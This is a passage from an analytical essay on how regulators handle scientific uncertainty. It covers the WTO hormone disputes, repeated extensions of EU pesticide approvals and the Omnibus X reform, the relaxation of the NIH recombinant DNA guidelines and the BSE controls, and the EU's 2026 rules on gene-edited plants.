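The panel dismissed the study, partly because it was unvalidated and partly because it measured only oestradiol, which was not among the five provisionally banned hormones. The Appellate Body held that the panel had demanded too much and should have explored whether the finding mattered for the other hormones. It could matter because the EU's scientific committee had relied on uncertainty about children's own hormone production when it declined to set a safe threshold for any of the six hormones. But the panel's second reason had some force, because a measurement of oestradiol bears on zeranol only if the two have similar effects in the body, and the EU was still arguing that they do at the appeal hearing.

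A government may also discover a risk that nobody has assessed. Lang's example comes from an earlier WTO case on genetically modified crops. Greece had banned a modified oilseed rape, partly because Greeks gather and eat wild plants that might acquire the crop's resistance to herbicides. Greece said the original assessment had not considered this. The EU's scientific committee replied that Greece had supplied no new information that would change the assessment, and the panel took this as a sign that the evidence was sufficient. Lang objects that assessing some risks does not prove there is enough evidence to assess every other risk. He is right, and the mistake is easy to make with any product whose safety has already been studied extensively.

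The Appellate Body also had to decide whether a more cautious government may find the same evidence insufficient where a less cautious one would not. The panel had said no, reasoning that the existence and size of a risk do not depend on how much of it people will accept. The Appellate Body thought this too rigid, because a government that aims for more protection may need data that the international experts never examined. But it insisted that the chosen level of protection must not determine the answer in advance. This limit matters because the EU had described its aim as no risk at all from unnecessary extra residues, and it is hard to imagine a study that could prove the absence of any risk.

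The Appellate Body did not decide whether the provisional ban on the five hormones was lawful, because the facts were too contested and the panel had made too many errors. One error was consulting two experts, including Boobis, whose institutional affiliations compromised the panel's impartiality. The legality of the ban was still unresolved more than ten years after the first ruling.

The 2008 report may have mattered more for how WTO judges work. Du (2010), in *Standard of Review under the SPS Agreement after EC Hormones II*, argues that panels had come close to redoing governments' scientific assessments, and that the Appellate Body then endorsed a more deferential review focused on procedure. If Du is right, the duties to search and to review are more important than before, because judges can enforce these procedural duties without deciding who is right about the science.

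### If the government never does the research

The Appellate Body treats the search for evidence as a condition of keeping the measure, so a government that does not look for the missing information loses the protection of Article 5.7 and usually the legal basis for its restriction. Lang thinks this is wrong. He imagines a country that restricts a product because of real but incomplete evidence of danger, then neglects the research. The danger is as plausible as it was when the restriction began, yet the restriction has become unlawful. He would treat the neglect as a separate breach, and the WTO would order the government to do the research while the restriction stayed in place.

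He gives four reasons. The first is the wording of Article 5.7, which says in one sentence that governments "may" adopt provisional measures and in another that they "shall" seek information. The drafters could easily have written "provided that" if they had meant seeking information to be a condition. The second is the perverse result just described, which would be especially harsh on countries that cannot afford the studies. The third is that the ruling gave Japan no guidance on whether doing the research would have saved its rule. Because Japan had failed on research and review, the judges never examined whether the evidence was insufficient to begin with.

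Lang's fourth reason is that the government would face an impossible requirement if Article 5.7 no longer applied. It would fall back under the ordinary rule and have to base its restriction on a risk assessment, but in his example there is not enough evidence to make one. The government could still comply by lifting the restriction, so this is less of a contradiction than it sounds, but Lang wants to avoid that outcome.

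The United States objected in the Japanese case that this reading would make Article 5.7 meaningless, because governments could keep provisional measures indefinitely. Lang replies that governments would still have to show that the evidence was insufficient and that they had some evidence of a risk. That is a good answer for Japan's rule on fruit varieties. On the American account, there was no evidence that variety mattered, so the rule should have failed without any need to examine Japan's research.

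This answer works poorly for the hormone ban, where some evidence of harm existed. The first condition, that the evidence be insufficient, offers little protection against delay in that case, because the evidence stays insufficient until someone improves it. Insufficiency is the transitory state the Appellate Body described only if someone is working to end it. A government that prefers the ban could keep it by doing nothing.

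The EU paid for the 17 studies and had EFSA publish a call for new data, which CORDIS's *EFSA issues call for growth promoting hormone data* announced. In 2007, EFSA reported that scientists had developed more sensitive ways of detecting hormone residues, but that laboratories had not used them widely. As a result, there was too little data on the types and amounts of hormones in the meat to estimate people's exposure. Without that estimate, EFSA could not judge whether the hormones contributed to the correlation between eating red meat and certain cancers. It found no grounds to revise the earlier assessments.

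The conclusion that nothing had changed therefore rested at least as much on missing measurements as on a confirmed danger. Tracing cancers over decades is slow and difficult, but testing meat on a fairly large scale was clearly possible, since two of the Commission's earlier projects had each set out to test 500 samples for growth promoters.

The EU still banned growth hormones in meat production in 2026, according to G4Food's *Uniunea Europeană oprește importurile de carne de vită din Brazilia*. The "provisional" part of the ban was by then 23 years old. The risk estimate behind the permanent part has not become much more precise either. taz's *„Hormonfleisch“-Importe aus Brasilien* reports that, after inspectors found Brazilian beef from cattle treated with oestradiol in October 2025, the Commission maintained that the available data do not allow a reliable estimate of the cancer risk.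 Its scientific committee had said the same in 1999.

The ban may still be justified, because a society may reasonably refuse to accept even a small, unquantified risk of cancer in exchange for faster-growing cattle. But that is a lasting political choice, and calling the ban provisional implies that the decision awaits more evidence about the risk.

A compromise between Lang and the United States seems possible. A court could leave the restriction in force for a limited time while the government carries out specified research, and let it lapse if the government does not try. Fixed expiry dates put similar pressure on companies that hold approvals. The deadline should apply to starting and funding the studies rather than finishing them, because some research done in good faith takes decades. This would fit the wording of Article 5.7, which requires governments to seek information but not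 to find it. Lang suggests that WTO members experiment with continuing supervision after a judgment, though he would not let the restriction lapse.

### Who pays for the evidence

The burden of proof falls differently from one rule to the next, and so does the incentive to pay for the missing evidence.

| Rule | Who has to produce the evidence | Result if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| EU approval before sale, as for pesticides | The company | The product stays off the market |
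| The WTO's ordinary rule | The government that restricts | The restriction is unlawful |
| Article 5.7 as the Appellate Body reads it | The government, after it restricts | The restriction becomes unlawful |
| Article 5.7 as Lang reads it | The government, after it restricts | The restriction stays, but the government is in breach |
| The EU directive of 2003 on the five hormones | The Commission | The restriction stays |

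In a WTO dispute, the burden of proof is more divided than the table suggests. The country challenging a provisional measure normally has to make an initial case that the evidence is sufficient. It can cite an international assessment such as JECFA's, which counts as evidence but does not settle the question. The restricting government then has to identify the gaps in that evidence. In 2008 the Appellate Body found that the panel had put too much of the burden on the EU. But it agreed that the EU had to identify the gaps itself and that the panel did not have to look for others.

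The party with the duty to do research also lacked the existing data. European taxpayers paid for the 17 studies, while the countries that had authorised the hormones held the files on which they had based their approvals. The Commission asked the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for these files in several letters in 1998 and early 1999. By 2001 it had received nothing from any of the four, and it could not force them to answer.

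Under the hormone directive, exporters and manufacturers lose sales for as long as the question stays open, which gives them a reason to pay for research, but a company will finance a study only if it thinks the result could change the decision. The EU's committee had found no safe threshold for any of the hormones, and the directive specifies no residue level or other finding that would end the ban. A manufacturer could spend years measuring residues without knowing what figure would be low enough.

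## Approvals that expire and reviews on demand

EU pesticide law, unlike the hormone directive, sets a deadline for new evidence. Under time-limited approval, the approval of an active substance lapses after a fixed number of years unless the producer shows again that the substance is safe. Article 21 of the same law also allows review on demand, in which an approval stands until the Commission decides to re-examine it, as it did with the neonicotinoids.

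If nobody acts, a time-limited approval ends and the product leaves the market, whereas an approval without an expiry date continues. An expiry date therefore makes the producer pay for new safety studies, while review on demand leaves regulators or publicly funded scientists to find any problems. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the expiry dates for most active substances, in a package called Omnibus X that was still before the European Parliament a year later.

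### The renewal procedure

A first approval lasts at most 10 years and a renewal at most 15. The limit is seven years for candidates for substitution, which are substances that the EU has approved despite properties that raise concern about health or the environment. The judges in the EU General Court's *Pollinis France v European Commission* (2025) went through the renewal procedure in detail:

1. The producer applies at least three years before the approval expires and lists the new data it will submit.
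2. One member state, the rapporteur, checks that the application is complete and on time. The producer then sends in its full dossier.
3. The rapporteur assesses whether the substance still meets the legal criteria and sends a draft report to the Commission and EFSA.
4. EFSA collects comments, asks the producer for more data if necessary, and publishes its conclusion.
5. The Commission presents a renewal report and a draft regulation to a committee of the member states.
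6. The Commission adopts the decision.

The whole procedure should take no more than three years, and every step has a deadline except the last, which can therefore run long. For example, EFSA finished its conclusion on the fungicide flutolanil in March 2023, but almost three years later the member states' committee had still not given its opinion.

Under Article 17 of the pesticide regulation, if an approval is about to expire before the renewal decision for reasons beyond the producer's control, the Commission extends it for long enough to finish the procedure. Otherwise manufacturers and farmers would lose a product because officials were slow. But the expiry date is then strict only for the producer, which can lose its approval by applying too late. When the authority is late, the product stays on sale based on an old assessment.

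### Boscalid's seven extensions

The approval of the fungicide boscalid took effect on 1 August 2008 and was due to end on 31 July 2018. The application for renewal arrived in June 2015. Slovakia, the rapporteur, published its draft report in November 2018, after the original end date. In August 2019 EFSA asked for further information on 122 points, and the producer replied within about a month. Boscalid then needed an extra assessment of whether it disrupts hormones. The Commission extended the approval by a year five times between 2018 and 2022, and in May 2023 extended it a sixth time, to 15 April 2026.

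Pollinis France, an environmental association, asked the Commission to reconsider the fifth extension and went to court when it refused. The Commission argued that the law does not limit the number of extensions and that the earlier ones were irrelevant. It also thought several short extensions were better than one long one.

The court ruled against the Commission on 19 November 2025. It held that an extension must be temporary and exceptional, and that the Commission must work out for each substance how long the remaining steps will take. The Commission had instead given 50 substances the same one-year extension without explaining why. It must also consider the total length of the procedure, because a fifth extension can look as harmless as the first if judges examine it alone. The court would not accept extensions that keep a substance on the market for far longer than its original approval,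 since renewal would then have no practical effect.

They also criticised the Commission for not examining the producer's part in the delay. Pollinis suspected that gaps in the producer's data had slowed the assessment. The Commission dismissed this as speculation and pointed to Slovakia's lateness, but the court held that a producer can meet every deadline and still contribute to a delay. The Court of Justice of the EU announced this judgment together with parallel judgments on a sixth extension for the fungicide dimoxystrobin and a fourth for glyphosate.

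Boscalid stayed on the market. The court annulled only the Commission's refusal to reconsider an extension that had run out in 2023. Three months after the judgment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/372* (2026) extended boscalid's approval for the seventh time, along with the approvals of 28 other substances. EFSA had still not reached a conclusion, more than ten years after the application. The new expiry date is 31 March 2028, according to COLEAD's *Plant protection product (PPP) status changes introduced in the European Union* (2026). The approval was originally for ten years and will have lasted 19 years and eight months by that date.

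The Commission now sets the length of an extension according to the stage the procedure has reached: 12 months if the committee's opinion is pending, about 20 to 24 months if EFSA has yet to conclude, and 42 months if the rapporteur has not finished. The 42-month extension is longer than the whole procedure should take. Twelve of the 29 substances receive it, including the insecticide pyridaben, whose rapporteur accepted the application as complete in May 2018.

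The Commission did less on the producers' role, stating in a single sentence that the delays for all 29 substances were beyond the producers' control. Yet EFSA was still waiting for data on pyrethrins that it had requested in August 2023. The producer may have been within its time limit, but the court had said that this is not enough. The case-by-case check also has an odd gap. The Commission extended pyrimethanil's approval by 12 months because the committee's opinion was pending, although COLEAD's list includes a regulation, published the day before, that renewed the approval until 2041.

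### What the renewals have caught

Renewal has removed dangerous products despite its delays. The EU authorised chlorpyrifos, an insecticide used on fruit, vegetables and cereals, in 2006. In 2019 EFSA concluded that it could not determine a safe level of exposure, and a decision in January 2020 gave member states three months to withdraw every product containing it, according to UA.News's *EU may abolish regular pesticide reviews*. The concern was damage to children's developing brains. A ten-year approval from 2006 should have ended by 2016, so the decision came at least three years late.

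Chlorpyrifos was also one of the few substances that the Commission examined under Article 21, according to *ЕС променя правилата за одобрение на пестицидите*, a report by the Bulgarian public broadcaster BNT. That review did not lead to a ban, which came only at renewal. BNT reports that the review on demand of the neonicotinoids led to restrictions, and that the final ban again came at renewal.

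The campaign network PAN Europe puts the number of substances removed in this way since 2011 at 54. Its *Food and feed safety simplification omnibus* (2026) attributes all 54 to the renewal process and the risks that process identified. The underlying count, in the annex to PAN Europe's *‘Food and feed safety omnibus’ threatens pesticide rules*, starts with 162 substances that lost their approval. It then subtracts 108 that producers abandoned by not applying, withdrawing their application or failing to supply required data, which leaves 54.

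Of these 54 substances, 19 were candidates for substitution, which the annex does not break down further. Among the other 35, reassessment identified a risk in 31 cases, an Article 21 review did so in one, and PAN Europe does not know the reason for three. Renewal therefore removed between 31 and 53 substances because of an identified risk, depending on how many of the candidates for substitution and the three unexplained cases were also removed that way.

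BNT reports a separate count by BR Data, the data team of the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. Of 241 conventional substances due for reassessment since June 2011, 54 failed because they proved more dangerous than regulators had thought at first approval. Two more failed because a risk could not be ruled out, and producers dropped 111. The number 54 appears in both counts partly by coincidence, since they sort the cases differently. In both counts, reassessment removed roughly 50 substances, or about a fifth of those due for it.

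It is harder to say how many of these substances would have been caught by review on demand. PAN Europe thinks the harmful ones would very probably still be on sale without renewals. Its count seems to support this, since it contains only one removal under Article 21 in about 15 years. But a regulator who knows that a full renewal is coming has little reason to start a separate review, so the Commission might use Article 21 more often if renewals stopped.

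The abandoned substances are also difficult to classify. The producer of chromafenozide, an insecticide used on apples, gave it up for financial reasons. Other companies told BR Data that reassessment was too expensive or complicated, and one had expected its substance to fail. Some of these withdrawals presumably prevented harm, while others were in effect false alarms in which a safe product with modest sales disappeared because nobody would pay for a new dossier. Without the studies, nobody can tell which withdrawals prevented harm.

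### Omnibus X

The European Commission's main argument against fixed dates is that they waste scarce expertise. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) counts 210 active substances in renewal in December 2025, all going through the same intensive procedure whatever their risk. National authorities lack the staff to keep up, and applications for new and possibly safer substances wait in the same queue. Industry also complains about the delays. Peter Jaeken of Belplant, which represents pesticide companies in Belgium and Luxembourg, says in BNT's *Иска ли Европа да намали употребата на пестициди на своя територия?* that approval takes seven to nine years in the EU and two to three in Canada.

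The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would remove expiry dates from most approvals. It would keep time limits for candidates for substitution, for substances approved by exception to fight a serious danger to crops, and wherever the risk assessment gives a reason for one. The Commission could select other substances for a full renewal or a narrower "targeted reassessment". The proposal would also keep Article 21. National authorisations of the finished products would still expire.

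The number of substances that would benefit is disputed. *European Commission opens the door to greater pesticide use in agriculture* (De La Feld, 2025) reports that an EU official denied that the majority would be renewed indefinitely. The Commission's own documents, however, refer to "most active substances". The two statements are consistent if the official was referring to the early years, because substances already in renewal would have to complete it first. PAN Europe's French member calculates that only 49, including glyphosate, would receive unlimited approval immediately if the law took effect in January 2027.

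That transition weakens the Commission's case, because the 210 pending renewals would continue and the reform would do little to reduce the current backlog. EFSA's director wrote in May 2026, in replies cited by PAN Europe, that about 50 more staff could clear the backlog in three years. The Commission expects that ending routine renewals would save €49.6 million a year in dossier costs and fees, or almost €1 million for each of those 50 people. However, companies would receive the savings, while the salaries would have to come from public budgets or higher fees. Extra EFSA staff would also not be enough while national authorities are delaying reports such as the one on pyridaben. The proposal would let those authorities ask EFSA for help, which is sensible and does not require unlimited approvals.

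The member states took a more cautious position on 30 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times, the Council would grant unlimited approval only to low-risk substances. Most others would get 15 years at first approval and 25 at each renewal. To compensate for the longer intervals, EFSA would regularly search the scientific literature and monitoring data for signs of danger, according to the Czech farming newsletter Agri update (2026).

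Parliament has no position yet. Its two lead negotiators, Herbert Dorfmann of the centre-right EPP and Michele Picaro of the conservative ECR, failed to reach agreement with the other political groups on 23 November 2026. They planned to try again on 14 December, with a committee vote to follow in January or February 2027.

By then, more than 2,000 scientists from 39 countries had signed an open letter opposing the proposal, and 52 medical societies and organisations had asked for the law to be suspended until there was an independent assessment of its effects. Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, concluded that the EU could not maintain the present level of protection under the proposal. Copa-Cogeca, the largest European farmers' organisation, supports the change because farmers facing new pests and extreme weather want the widest possible choice of products, but some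 smaller farmers' groups oppose it.

Dorfmann replies that "unlimited" does not mean "unconditional", because regulators could still re-examine or withdraw an approval at any time if new evidence revealed a risk (Boursorama, 2026). He is right about the law, since the Commission needs no new evidence to open an Article 21 review and needs only a reasonable doubt to restrict a substance. But his answer does not address how long it would take anyone to act on new evidence.

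### How long new evidence waits

Suppose a study revealing a danger is equally likely to appear at any time between two scheduled reviews. The wait until the next review can then be anywhere from almost nothing to almost the whole interval, and on average it is half the interval.

| Rule | First approval | Each renewal | Average wait for the next scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Up to 10 years | Up to 15 years | 5 years, later 7.5 |
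| Council's position, ordinary substances | 15 years | 25 years | 7.5 years, later 12.5 |
| Commission's proposal, most substances | Unlimited | None | No scheduled review |

Late decisions lengthen the wait. If the latest extension runs in full, boscalid's first interval will have lasted 19 years and eight months, and the average wait will have been almost 10 years instead of five.

Review on demand shortens it. Suppose that EFSA's searches catch a share *p* of the important findings and that each one leads to a decision within two years. (With the neonicotinoids, the Commission took about 14 months from the bee studies to the restrictions.) The findings that EFSA misses wait for the next renewal. With 25-year intervals the average wait is then

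2*p* + 12.5(1 − *p*) years.

This equals the 7.5 years of the present 15-year interval when *p* is about 0.48. EFSA would have to catch nearly half the important findings to match today's scheduled renewals, and somewhat more in practice because Article 21 already catches a few. That seems achievable for a substance as closely studied as glyphosate. Under the Commission's proposal, a finding that nobody picks up would go unreviewed indefinitely.

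The calculation overstates the case for review on demand because it assumes that the evidence appears regardless of the rule. Much of that evidence is produced only because a renewal is due. PAN Europe notes that renewal is the only time companies automatically have to submit a complete and current set of safety data, and that their applications must cover the last ten years of peer-reviewed literature. Companies must also report any harmful effects they learn of between renewals, but this duty does not require them to look for any. For an obscure fungicide that few university researchers study, a literature search may find nothing because no one has done the relevant studies.

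The Commission replies that it could order a full renewal, which would again require new data from the producer. But it would first have to choose the substance. It would take member states' requests into account but would not have to follow them, and PAN Europe says that it has not always acted on such requests under Article 21, for example on pesticides containing the persistent chemicals known as PFAS. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, proposes in *Food and feed safety simplification omnibus* that EFSA should have the right to call for a reassessment. This would help, since EFSA is the body most likely to notice a new danger, but the Commission should also be required to respond by a set date.

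After a decision against a substance, farmers and dealers still get a grace period to use up stocks. This period is currently limited to 18 months and is not meant for substances that fail on health or environmental grounds. The Commission would allow up to three years where farmers have no reasonable alternative, and would include substances that fail on those grounds as long as the concern is not immediate. The Council supports the three-year maximum. According to dpa-AFX's *EU-Staaten gegen unbefristete Zulassung von Pestiziden*, the Leopoldina objects that this prolongs avoidable exposure to substances whose risks the authorities have already found unacceptable.

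The Commission published its proposal without an impact assessment. *EU-kommissionen medger risker med nytt förslag om bekämpningsmedel*, a Miljö & Utveckling article that relies on PAN Europe, reports that Klaus Berend, the Commission's director for food safety, told the Dutch parliament that nobody can prove the reform will not weaken protection, and suggested waiting to see how the system works. No official could honestly have promised more about an untested system, but the Commission could have estimated how many of the 50 or so removals would also have happened under its new procedures, and how quickly.

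### Whether the boscalid judgment binds lawmakers

Two passages in the EU General Court's boscalid judgment seem to conflict with approvals that have no time limit. The court wrote that lawmakers themselves must comply with the precautionary principle when they make rules for pesticides. It also wrote that keeping unacceptable substances off the market requires periodic reassessment in light of that principle.

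But the judges were explaining the purpose of the time limits in the present regulation. They described regular reassessment as an approach "chosen by the legislature", which a later legislature can normally change. The case concerned the meaning of Article 17, which would no longer matter for an approval with no expiry date. The regulation also already approves one category, basic substances such as vinegar, for an unlimited time, so the precautionary principle can hardly require every approval to expire. The judgment is better read as an interpretation of current law than as a limit on Parliament and the Council.

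Opponents would therefore have to base a challenge on the EU treaties. PAN Europe cites a legal opinion that the proposal breaches the precautionary principle in Article 191 and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and that the lack of an impact assessment is itself a breach. Another argument is non-regression, the idea that environmental law should not reduce existing protection. Article 191 does not define precaution, and EU courts usually leave lawmakers wide discretion, so a challenge to the proposal's substance looks difficult. The complaint about the missing assessment has a partial precedent in the fipronil case, which the Commission mostly lost because it had not done one. However, that case concerned a Commission measure, while Omnibus X would be an act of Parliament and the Council.

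## Relaxing a rule when the danger proves smaller

Omnibus X would end scheduled checks on most pesticides without any finding that those pesticides are less dangerous than before. A regulator can also relax a rule because the danger has turned out smaller than people feared, as intended in the Communication of 2000. For example, American biologists restricted their own research in 1974, replaced the restriction with safety rules, and did not relax those rules until 1979.

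### Recombinant DNA research

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter in which it asked researchers to postpone the experiments that worried it most, such as putting DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. The request was not legally binding, and nobody had seen any harm from such work.

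In February 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference centre in California replaced the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with graded containment, which required stricter confinement for experiments that might be more dangerous. They had little new evidence of safety, since the pause had stopped the experiments that might have supplied it.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, issued detailed guidelines based on the agreement on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary careful laboratory practice to sealed rooms like those used for the deadliest germs. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria, and the guidelines banned some work, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

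Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time, jokes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the drafting committee had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He thinks the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. NIH had promised to revise them often but had set no procedure for doing so, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

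The molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines could have avoided one of the mistakes by consulting more specialists in infectious disease. Most of the research used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a gut bacterium, and these specialists understood better how unlikely it was to become an epidemic germ. They therefore already knew some of the evidence for relaxing the rules when the guidelines were written.

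NIH's advisory committee began a revision in January 1977, and in June scientists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, pooled old and new findings about the bacteria. At a hearing that December, most critics objected to the procedure, but some strongly challenged the lower containment levels. NIH then held further meetings with experts on viruses and plant diseases and changed the draft again, which suggests that the critics had found real weaknesses. Even a sound finding that the bacteria could not start an epidemic left open whether they might harm a person who swallowed them or pass their new DNA to a hardier strain.

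Other critics did not trust NIH to judge research it paid for. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* names the biochemist Erwin Chargaff among the scientists who warned against letting NIH regulate. The government partly accepted the point. It held another hearing in September 1978 and opened the advisory committee to more outsiders. The Congressional Research Service (1982) counts 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists.

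The revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments that NIH now judged harmless and reduced containment for others. They also set out a procedure for changing the guidelines further, or abolishing them once they were no longer needed. Anyone could propose a change, which the advisory committee discussed in open session before the NIH director decided. After that, NIH relaxed the rules much more quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies.

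By then researchers had tested one of the original fears directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice did not catch the virus from the live bacteria. The study tested only one virus in one weakened strain, so it proved little about other combinations. Opponents had sued in May 1977 to stop it, but a federal court refused in March 1978. Their lawsuit is hard to reconcile with precaution, because the study was designed to measure the risk that worried them, and the researchers worked under the strictest containment.

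Fredrickson ran NIH and wanted the research to continue, so he is not a neutral witness. He complains that opponents used the revision to extract more and more procedure. But he also admits that the final review took only a few extra weeks, and that afterwards nobody could fairly say NIH had failed to consult the public.

### Controls against mad cow disease

The EU has relaxed its controls against BSE more slowly and with far more data. Vets first diagnosed the disease in Britain in 1986. It spread through cattle feed containing protein from infected carcasses, and people who eat infected beef can develop a fatal brain disease. In July 1994 the EU banned mammalian protein in feed for cattle, sheep and goats, and in January 2001 it banned nearly all processed animal protein in feed for all farmed animals. From 2000, slaughterhouses across the EU had to remove the organs most likely to carry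 infection, such as the brain and spinal cord. Member states also tested around ten million cattle a year.

The number of cases fell from 2,167 in 2001 to 67 in 2009, according to the European Commission. Its plan of 2005, the European Commission's *TSE Road map*, made relaxation depend on the downward trend and included alternatives in case the trend stopped. Several steps followed:

- The age above which slaughterhouses had to remove a cow's backbone rose from 12 months to 24 in 2006, and to 30 in 2008.
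- In May 2006 the EU lifted the special restrictions on British cattle and beef, ten years after it had first banned their export.
- From 2009, a group of member states that grew to 17 could start testing healthy slaughtered cattle at 48 months instead of 30. The number of tests in the EU fell by about a quarter that year.

A fall in BSE cases does not by itself show that the controls are no longer needed, because the Commission credits the controls for the fall. The EU sensibly kept the ban on feeding cattle to cattle, continued to remove the riskiest organs, and relaxed measures that added less protection. By 2008, slaughterhouse testing cost €14.15 million for each infected animal it found. Continued testing could also reveal whether relaxing a measure had been a mistake, although slowly, because the disease takes years to appear.

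The feed ban took much longer to relax. In *The TSE Roadmap 2* (2010), the European Commission considered letting farmers feed pig protein to poultry and poultry protein to pigs, since BSE was very unlikely to spread between such animals. But inspectors could not reliably tell which species the protein came from, because processors had to treat mammalian protein at 133°C under pressure, which left fragments too small to identify well under a microscope. The member states therefore insisted on reliable tests before any change.

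A reference laboratory validated a DNA test for cattle and sheep material in 2012, one for pig in 2015 and one for poultry in 2018. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/1372* (2021) allowed the change 11 years after the roadmap. It cites an EFSA estimate from 2018 that infected material in feed would cause less than one new case of BSE a year. It also allowed gelatine and collagen from cattle in feed for pigs and poultry, after EFSA concluded in 2020 that the probability of this causing no new case was above 99 per cent. Most of the delay was therefore spent waiting for a way to enforce the rules. Without the tests, a mill could have mixed cattle protein into pig feed undetected, and the low risk estimates would have been of little use.

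The European Commission (2021) said that the prohibitions it was lifting no longer had any health justification. Lifting them applied the weak version of the precautionary principle. The EU kept the ban on feeding animals protein from their own species. *Animal protein in pig and poultry feed*, by the French food safety agency ANSES, recommended separate production lines to prevent mixing.

The remaining BSE rules are probably too strict. The European Commission wrote in December 2025 that the main regulation did not reflect the lower risk, and that some of its surveillance, disposal and trade requirements were excessive. The Omnibus X proposal would relax them. Industry and most national authorities agree, while a minority warn against weakening the protection. The savings are less certain than they appear from the Commission's figures. It expects to save €132 million a year on disposal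 by reclassifying about 445,000 tonnes of material. It describes the change as a 40 per cent reduction, but 445,000 tonnes is about 90 per cent of the present total of 490,000 tonnes. The estimate also depends on the expected results of scientific assessments that were still under way.

### Gene-edited plants

The EU's law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) dates from 2001, before breeders could edit a plant's DNA at a chosen point. In July 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the law also covered plants made with the newer methods, so they needed a full risk assessment and authorisation. Parliament and the Council adopted separate rules for these plants on 17 June 2026, although six member states had opposed the text in the Council in April and three, including Germany, had abstained. The new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the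 European Commission. Until then, the GMO rules continue to cover the plants.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants in which breeders have altered DNA at targeted places or added genetic material from other plants that could be crossed with them. Category 1 plants, which could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, are exempt from GMO law once an authority has verified that they qualify. The criteria limit the size and number of changes, allowing more changes in plants that carry more copies of their genome. All other plants covered by the regulation belong to category 2 and stay under GMO law, with some adaptations.

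The regulation excludes animals, fungi and microorganisms because scientists know less about them. Plants that carry rearranged genes cannot enter category 1, because EFSA found that they may pose new hazards. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) think the reform should have gone further. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, they list the lack of a route for farm animals and microorganisms among its limitations.

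Supporters cite comparisons with conventional breeding. Interia's *Nie wiemy, jaki to może mieć wpływ na ludzi* quotes Parliament's website, which says that EFSA and several national academies of science found no hazards in category 1 plants beyond those of conventional breeding. Supporters also point out that laboratories cannot distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA sequence, which makes the old rules hard to enforce. With pig and poultry feed, the lack of a test was a reason to keep the ban, but here it became a reason to relax the law. Treating the two cases differently is defensible only if the edited plant is as safe as the conventional one, so the argument from detection depends on the argument from safety.

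Opponents reject the comparison. In *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026), the German research group Testbiotech called the planned threshold of 20 genetic changes arbitrary and cited estimates that more than 90 per cent of gene-edited plants could reach the market without a mandatory environmental risk assessment. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said there was no evidence that the plants were safe for people, according to TASR's *Premiér*. The Slovak Academy of Sciences supports the regulation. ENSSER, a network of critical scientists, replied in *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation* that the Academy had offered no scientific arguments and that the existing evidence favoured withdrawal.

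Fico's claim goes too far, since EFSA has assessed these techniques repeatedly. Testbiotech has a better point, because a count of genetic changes does not measure danger, and a single change can give a plant an important new trait. The regulation partly reflects this by keeping plants bred to tolerate herbicides or to produce known insecticides out of category 1, however few changes they contain. But conventional breeders can also produce new traits without a GMO assessment, so anyone who worries about the trait rather than the technique should want similar checks on both kinds of plant.

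Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation (case C-1034/26), and German organic breeders have challenged it in the General Court (case T-622/26), according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. VLOG's *Slovakia considers legal action against EU deregulation of genetic engineering* lists campaigners' legal arguments: the precautionary principle, the Cartagena Protocol (an international treaty on modified organisms), consumer rights and the 2018 ruling. The last argument looks weak, because that ruling only interpreted the 2001 law, which Parliament and the Council were free to change.

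### Why rules outlast the danger

Safety is harder to demonstrate than harm. Suppose a product would make one person in 50,000 ill, with an illness that nothing else causes. One confirmed case would show that the danger exists. A study that found no cases would need about 150,000 people to rule out a risk of that size with 95 per cent confidence, because the chance of seeing no cases would then be

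(1 − 1/50,000)^150,000 ≈ 0.05.

A study needs twice as many people to rule out a risk half as large. No study can show that the risk is zero, so a regulator who waits for proof of complete safety will never relax a rule.

Officials also have their own reasons to wait. People who fall ill after a rule is relaxed can identify the decision that harmed them, whereas the burden of an unnecessary rule usually falls on many people who barely notice it. Consultation responses can also reflect the memory of victims. When Britain proposed to test healthy cattle only from the age of 72 months, the National Consumer Federation accepted the change but opposed ending the tests, and its reply to the government mentioned the families affected by the disease. A European Parliament committee was similarly uneasy about raising the age again.

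This account fits NIH less well. Its leaders pressed to relax the rules even though a laboratory accident would have been a disaster for them. The rules burdened scientists whom NIH funded, and those scientists complained constantly. Fear of blame probably delays relaxation most when the people burdened by unnecessary rules have no regular contact with the regulator.

Companies may defend a rule or want it relaxed. A firm that has already bought the equipment a rule requires may want to keep the rule, because new competitors must buy the same equipment. Other firms profit from the distinction the law creates. VLOG represents companies that market food as free of genetic engineering, and the breeders suing over the plant rules work for organic farms, which reject the technique. They may be right about the risks, but they also have a commercial interest in the old law. With BSE, the industry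 wants looser rules because it has to pay for disposal every year. This suggests that companies defend a rule mainly when they have already paid to comply with it or earn money from it.

Some of the delay comes from how rules are written. The NIH guidelines had no procedure for revision, and the main BSE regulation contains technical details that only Parliament and the Council can change. Omnibus X would let the Commission update more of those details as EFSA publishes new assessments. That would also make it easier to tighten the rules if BSE returned.

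### Non-regression

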